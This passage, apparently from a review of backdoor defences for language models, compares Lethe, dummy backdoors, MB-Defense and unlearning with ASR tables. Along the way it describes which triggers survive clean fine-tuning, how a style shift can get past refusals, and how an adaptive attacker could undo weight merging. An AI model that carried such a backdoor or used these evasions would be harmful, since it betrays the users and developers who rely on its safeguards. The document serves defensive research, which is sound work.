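Most of this pattern could depend on whether the clean data contradict the backdoor. Instructions in GPT-4o's style look much like other well-written instructions, so the clean examples probably taught the model to answer them politely. Few clean examples would contain "cf" or Shakespearean English. Kim and Lee's trigger was an unusual sentence structure that puts a subordinate clause first, while Iwahana and colleagues' was an ordinary question beginning with a word like "how" or "why". Harmful requests often take that form, so the refusal data may have contained the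 trigger.

Further training on clean text is an unreliable way to remove a backdoor with a rare trigger, because the clean examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. Bouger and colleagues trained backdoored models for 20 steps on about 84 million tokens of ordinary web text, and the backdoors remained as active as before. Xu and colleagues' backdoors also mostly survived continued fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues' German backdoor weakened only slowly.

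### Averaging the backdoor away

Chen and colleagues propose Lethe, a defence for a customer who sends a pretrained model and a dataset to an outside company for fine-tuning. The company may return a poisoned model, but the customer still has the original model and can check about a tenth of the data.

The customer first fine-tunes the original model on the checked data with LoRA. This produces a clean model that has learned roughly the same task. The next step is to merge it with the returned model by averaging their weights. Suppose that the original weights are W₀, that learning the task changed them by T, and that the backdoor changed them by B. The returned model is W₀ + T + B, and the customer's clean model is W₀ + T′, where T′ is similar to T. Their average is

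W₀ + (T + T′)/2 + B/2

Averaging preserves most of the task performance because both models have learned the task, but it halves the backdoor's change. The task and backdoor changes won't separate so neatly in a real network. Still, halving the backdoor's change can reduce the attack success rate (ASR) by much more than half, because greedy decoding won't start a payload unless its first token is the most likely one. By default, Lethe averages along an arc instead of a straight line, but the two methods had the same overall score in Chen and colleagues' tests.

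In the last step, which runs each time somebody uses the model, a program picks out keywords in the prompt and adds their dictionary definitions to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. In an attack on Llama-2 used as an emotion classifier, the definitions alone reduced the ASR from 100% to 98.2%, merging alone reduced it to 12.9%, and the two together reduced it to 3.1%.

Chen and colleagues also tested three attacks on generated text: AutoPoison, the virtual-prompt attack, and one in which a combination of topics spread over several turns of a chat triggers a harmful answer. They also used the virtual-prompt attack to insert a line of code. The table leaves out AutoPoison and compares Lethe with ordinary fine-tuning and with CleanGen, a defence that intervenes while the model is writing.

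| Model | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | CleanGen | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Topics across turns | 65.0% | 22.0% | 52.0% | 9.5% |
| GPT2-XL | Virtual prompt | 28.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Topics across turns | 38.0% | 18.5% | 9.0% | 8.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Virtual prompt | 43.0% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | Virtual prompt, code | 29.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
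| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Topics across turns | 75.0% | 55.0% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B) | Virtual prompt | 55.0% | 18.0% | 7.0% | 4.0% |

Lethe reduced the ASR in every case, but it didn't consistently outperform other defences, contrary to Chen and colleagues' claim. CleanGen did better in two of the seven tests, and fine-tuning did equally well in two others. Lethe can also damage a model that the attack has barely affected. After AutoPoison, which Chen and colleagues treat as a single-trigger attack, the DeepSeek model showed the attacker's behaviour only 5% of the time. Lethe eliminated this behaviour but lowered the model's score on clean inputs from 93% to 79%.

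An attacker who expects Lethe could try to counteract the merging by training a clean model and subtracting its changes from the poisoned one. Chen and colleagues tested this on emotion classification. Lethe still reduced the ASR to between 8.6% and 15.3% on five models, but the 15.3% was on Llama-2, where Lethe had reduced the ordinary attack's ASR to 3.1%. They did not test such an attack on written payloads. Lethe also depends on the original model being clean, because if its pretraining was poisoned, both models in the average would have the backdoor.

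### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove it

Iwahana and colleagues add a backdoor of the defender's own, which they call a dummy backdoor, and then remove it. Suppose a model may have a hidden trigger that makes it comply with harmful requests. To add the dummy backdoor, the defender chooses another trigger, such as an invented word, and fine-tunes the model on 200 harmful requests that contain it, each with a harmful answer. The defender also includes harmful requests without the word, answered with refusals. To remove the dummy backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the same word, all answered with refusals. In the experiments, this also removed most of the unknown backdoor.

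To see why this might work, Iwahana and colleagues measured how a trigger t changes the model's internal activations h. They averaged

h(x with t) − h(x)

over a set of inputs and compared the result for different triggers. In the middle and later layers, two jailbreak triggers of the same type changed the activations in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1. Even an inserted word and a writing style had a similarity of 0.6 to 0.8. Training the model to resist this change for one trigger could therefore also make it resist the other.

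The table gives the ASR for the unknown trigger before and after the defence, for models that were already poisoned when the defender received them.

| Unknown trigger | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% → 1.0% | 84.8% → 1.0% | 77.8% → 0.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% → 7.1% | 87.9% → 3.0% | 86.9% → 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% → 2.0% | 74.7% → 1.0% | 54.5% → 0.0% |

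Training Llama-3.1-8B on refusals without first planting a dummy backdoor left the attack success rate between 24% and 88%, so planting the dummy backdoor makes a difference. General helpfulness hardly changed for Llama and Qwen, but Mistral's score fell from about 4.6 out of 10 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

The figures for the Shakespearean style probably overstate the attack's effect. In a separate test, models poisoned only with the random string failed to refuse 77% to 86% of harmful requests written in a Biblical style. Restyling a request can apparently get past a model's refusals without a planted trigger, or change the request so much that the model no longer recognises it.

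The main weakness is that the dummy backdoor needs the same kind of payload as the unknown one. When the dummy payload was a fixed insult at the start of the answer, removing the dummy backdoor barely affected a jailbreak backdoor. When both backdoors produced the insult, the defence cut the unknown one's ASR from at least 96% to at most 3%. A defender can easily guess that an attacker might want a jailbreak, but is less likely to guess that the attacker wants to slant answers about one company.

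Kim and Lee's MB-Defense seems to need no such guess. While training the model, the developer adds four triggers, each in 1% of the examples and each paired with a string of meaningless words. The developer then makes four copies of each of 128 clean examples, one with each trigger, and trains the model to prefer the proper answer to the meaningless one. Kim and Lee tested this on Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, using four types of attacker's trigger and two payloads, rude replies and refusals. The ASR fell from between 36% and 96% to at most 3.7% in all 16 combinations. Qwen3-8B lost some accuracy, following 77% to 89% of clean instructions correctly after the defence, compared with 90% for an unpoisoned model.

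How well MB-Defense works depends on the number of added triggers. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, one added trigger left the sentence-structure backdoor with an ASR of 99.1%. Two or four triggers reduced the ASR of every attack to 1.8% or less, but six left it between 38.5% and 97.2%. Kim and Lee suggest that too many triggers teach the model to react to anything unusual. A developer can't measure the ASR of an unknown trigger, so they can't check whether four is also the right number for another model.

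It is unclear why MB-Defense works with unrelated payloads when Iwahana and colleagues' method doesn't. The number of triggers can't be the whole reason, because a single added trigger was enough against three of Kim and Lee's four attacks on the small model.

Bouger and colleagues found that fixed-sentence backdoors largely survived the removal of other kinds, which also suggests that payloads matter. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on web text in which 1% of the documents contained its trigger, followed by the ordinary continuation. About 200 documents containing the trigger were enough. They then compared how the model's activations changed with how they changed when each of the other backdoors was removed directly. The more similar the changes, the more removing the first backdoor weakened the other, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in four models. In Llama-3.1-8B,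 for example, removing either of the backdoors that changed upper or lower case also suppressed the French one. All the triggers were sequences of three unusual words, so the model may partly have learned to ignore such sequences.

Bouger and colleagues propose planting and removing harmless backdoors as a kind of vaccination, but have not yet tested this against an attack designed by someone else. The other defences are also incomplete, and most require knowledge or data that a developer may not have.

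| Defence | What the defender needs | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|
| ONION, as Kim and Lee used it | A second language model | Jailbreaks |
| Sun and colleagues' reverse model | Clean pairs of inputs and outputs | Slight changes to otherwise correct answers |
| Li and colleagues' trigger inversion | The weights, a list of possible answers and 50 clean examples of each | Free text, writing styles |
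| *ToxScreen*'s list of candidates | The weights and the attacker's aim | Triggers missing from the list |
| Lethe | The returned weights, the clean original model and about 10% of the data, checked | A poisoned original model |
| MB-Defense | Control of training and 128 clean examples | Jailbreaks, several attackers at once |
| Dummy backdoor | The weights, the attacker's aim and examples of both behaviours | Attackers who know about the defence |
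| Backdoor unlearning | The weights and one known trigger | Jailbreaks, writing styles |
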